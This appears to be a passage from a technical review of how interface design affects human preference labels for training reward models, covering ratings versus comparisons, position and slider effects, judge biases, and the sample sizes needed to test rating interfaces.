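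Raters may not notice when an interface shows the wrong response as their choice. Wu had 50 people compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. In 91% of these cases, people wrote a justification without mentioning the mistake, and some praised the response they had rejected. Some may have noticed but not said so at the time, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, often only in a questionnaire at the end. But a developer can't rely on raters to report a faulty button, or treat a fluent justification as proof that the label is right. Wu's justification page displayed only one response. Keeping both on the screen, with the chosen one marked, would probably make such mistakes easier to spot.

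### Ratings against comparisons

Developers who turn ratings into comparisons assume that raters who give A a 5 and B a 4 would also choose A if they saw the two together. HelpSteer2 allows a partial check, because the same raters first rated each response and then compared the two. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of the preference at 0.90. Still, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, perhaps partly by chance. In 7.4% of all pairs, the ratings differed but the comparison averaged out to no preference.

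The correlation may be high partly because raters wanted their two answers to match. Even so, Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that direct comparisons were more useful than comparisons derived from ratings for training Bradley–Terry reward models.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected the two kinds of judgment independently. People rated responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model, on a scale from 1 to 7. For comparisons, they could choose either response or "equal". The results for 500 pairs were:

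| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem. But in most mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs.

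Ordinary disagreement between raters may explain much of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. The researchers also checked how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting half a match if only one side said "equal", and got 62.7%. By the same method, ratings and comparisons matched 63.1% of the time (40.6% full matches, plus half of the 45.0% that were half matches). Answers therefore differed about as much between formats as between people using the same format. The two figures aren't strictly equivalent, since the first sets one person against three, but the experiment doesn't show that the format caused most of the mismatches.

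Ties were more common with ratings (40.8%) than with comparisons (30.9%). People gave many responses the top score of 7, and any two responses with that score count as tied, even if a rater who saw them together would prefer one.

The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference model, selection based on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points over Alpaca alone, and selection based on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were almost the same, at 5.0 points for selection based on ratings and 4.3 for selection based on comparisons.

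Later studies mostly repeated this work with automated judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each response separately. For pairs created to be equal in quality, the judges gave ties 85% to 93% of the time when scoring separately and 2% to 7% of the time when comparing directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that judges' scores and comparisons often conflicted, especially on hard items.

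These results don't show whether people are equally easy to distract. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected data that would allow a better test of this. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, it has 25 ratings of each of 15 responses and 25 comparisons of each of 10 pairs. Researchers could randomly split the answers in one format into two halves and check whether the halves match each other better than they match the answers in the other format.

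### Sliders, midpoints and left-right order

Kern and colleagues point to decades of survey research in which the order of questions and answer options changed people's answers, especially about opinions. Smaller details of a rating scale could matter too, but few have been tested with people rating model responses.

A slider's starting position can make missing answers look like real ones. If the handle starts at 50, a rater who ignores it looks the same as one who finds both responses equally likely to be better. If it starts at 0, ignoring it looks like a strong preference. A form can hide the handle until the rater clicks on the scale, so that an untouched slider counts as a missing answer.

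A scale with more points produces fewer accidental ties but doesn't necessarily capture more information. If ratings were spread evenly and at random, two responses would tie 14% of the time on a 7-point scale and 1% of the time on a 100-point scale. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person scored two near-identical exchanges in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. A five-point difference is therefore weak evidence that a rater prefers one response to another.

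Without a label, raters could use the midpoint of a rating scale to mean "about the same", "unsure" or "no opinion". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* labeled it "about the same". Comparing datasets with and without a midpoint wouldn't isolate its effect, because their prompts, models and raters also differ.

Position can influence people's choices even when the options are identical. In a well-known experiment that Wu recounts, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason. The preference for the second response in HelpSteer2 was far smaller and may not have come from its position.

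Randomising which response appears on the left stops position from favouring one model overall, but position can still make individual labels wrong. A developer can measure the effect by showing the same pairs in both orders to different raters. If 60% choose A when it is on the left and 66% when it is on the right, position changes the result by six percentage points, and the best estimate of A's share is the average, 63%.

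The evidence from people judging chatbot responses or other model-written text is uneven:

| Feature | Evidence on model-written text |
|---|---|
| Ratings or comparisons | Tested on the same responses by Bansal and colleagues |
| Display of claims | Tested on ten pairs in *DxHF* |
| Word highlighting | Tested on summaries by Gooding and colleagues, together with a new task |
| Two or five answer options | Tested by Du, with five raters per format |
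| Left-right order | Uneven choices in HelpSteer2, but no experiment |
| One screen or several | Tested only on tweets by Kern and colleagues |
| Labelled midpoint | None from these teams |
| Slider's starting position | None from these teams |

### How to test an interface

The simplest way for a developer to test whether a more prominent tie button changes how often raters use it is to give all raters the same items and randomly assign each rater to the old or new version. If raters chose their own version, or everyone switched at once, the developer couldn't separate the button's effect from differences between raters or weeks.

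Each rater could also use both versions, as in *DxHF*. This removes differences between people from the comparison, so the developer needs fewer raters. But raters who use the version with a prominent tie button first may still remember that ties are allowed when they switch to the old one. Half the raters should start with each version, and the developer should also analyze the first round separately.

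The number of judgments depends on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. Suppose raters choose a tie 22% of the time in the old version, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 27%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of independent judgments needed per version is then

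(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.22 × 0.78 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.05², or about 1,160.

Judgments by the same rater aren't independent, because some people click "tie" more readily than others. The within-rater correlation, r, measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (all the same). If each rater gives m judgments, the developer has to multiply the total number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 50 judgments per rater and an r of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, which raises the total to about 4,000 per version.

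| Judgments per rater | Judgments needed per version | Raters needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| 10 | 1,680 | 168 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 200 | 12,700 | 64 |

Giving each rater more items helps less and less. With this correlation, at least 58 raters per version would be needed even if each rated an unlimited number of items. At the same correlation, five raters per format, as in the comparison by Du, provide at most as much information as 100 independent judgments. A test of the tie button with that many raters could reliably detect a rise from 22% to about 40%, but not to 27%.

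The analysis also has to account for repeated judgments by the same person. One simple way is to average each rater's answers and then compare the averages, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) did for 259 people who judged videos of simulated driving. The correlation of 0.05 used here is only an assumption, and a pilot with a few dozen raters can give a better estimate.

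A rise in ties doesn't show whether the new version is better. Raters may be reporting real indifference that they used to hide, or they may be saving effort. Items with known answers can help distinguish the two. *PATS* (2026), in which teachers compared tutoring dialogues, included a few control pairs in which one dialogue was clearly better, to identify inattentive raters. To test a tie button, the developer could also include pairs that differ only in trivial wording. More ties on those pairs would be a good sign, while more ties on pairs with a clear winner would suggest that raters are reading less carefully. To test a "cannot tell" button, the developer could add proofs that most of the raters can't check.

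Repeating items shows whether raters give the same answer twice. The form should hide earlier choices and put other items between the repeats. It should also swap the left and right responses the second time, so that a rater who always clicks the left one doesn't look consistent. Consistency was 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. To detect an improvement to 75%, a developer would need about 650 repeated comparisons per version, and more if each rater repeats several.

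Raters also need time to get used to a new version. In the study by Gooding and colleagues, agreement was still rising near the end. The developer should therefore start with practice items and check whether the difference between versions shrinks during the test.

Finally, the developer can train a reward model on the labels from each version, but the model's accuracy may not reveal a problem. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive: it halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the small model and about 33% for a larger one.

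Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Wu reversed these labels artificially, but real raters are also most likely to be unsure about close pairs. A developer should therefore compare the two versions on those pairs separately, because an average over all items could hide the damage.
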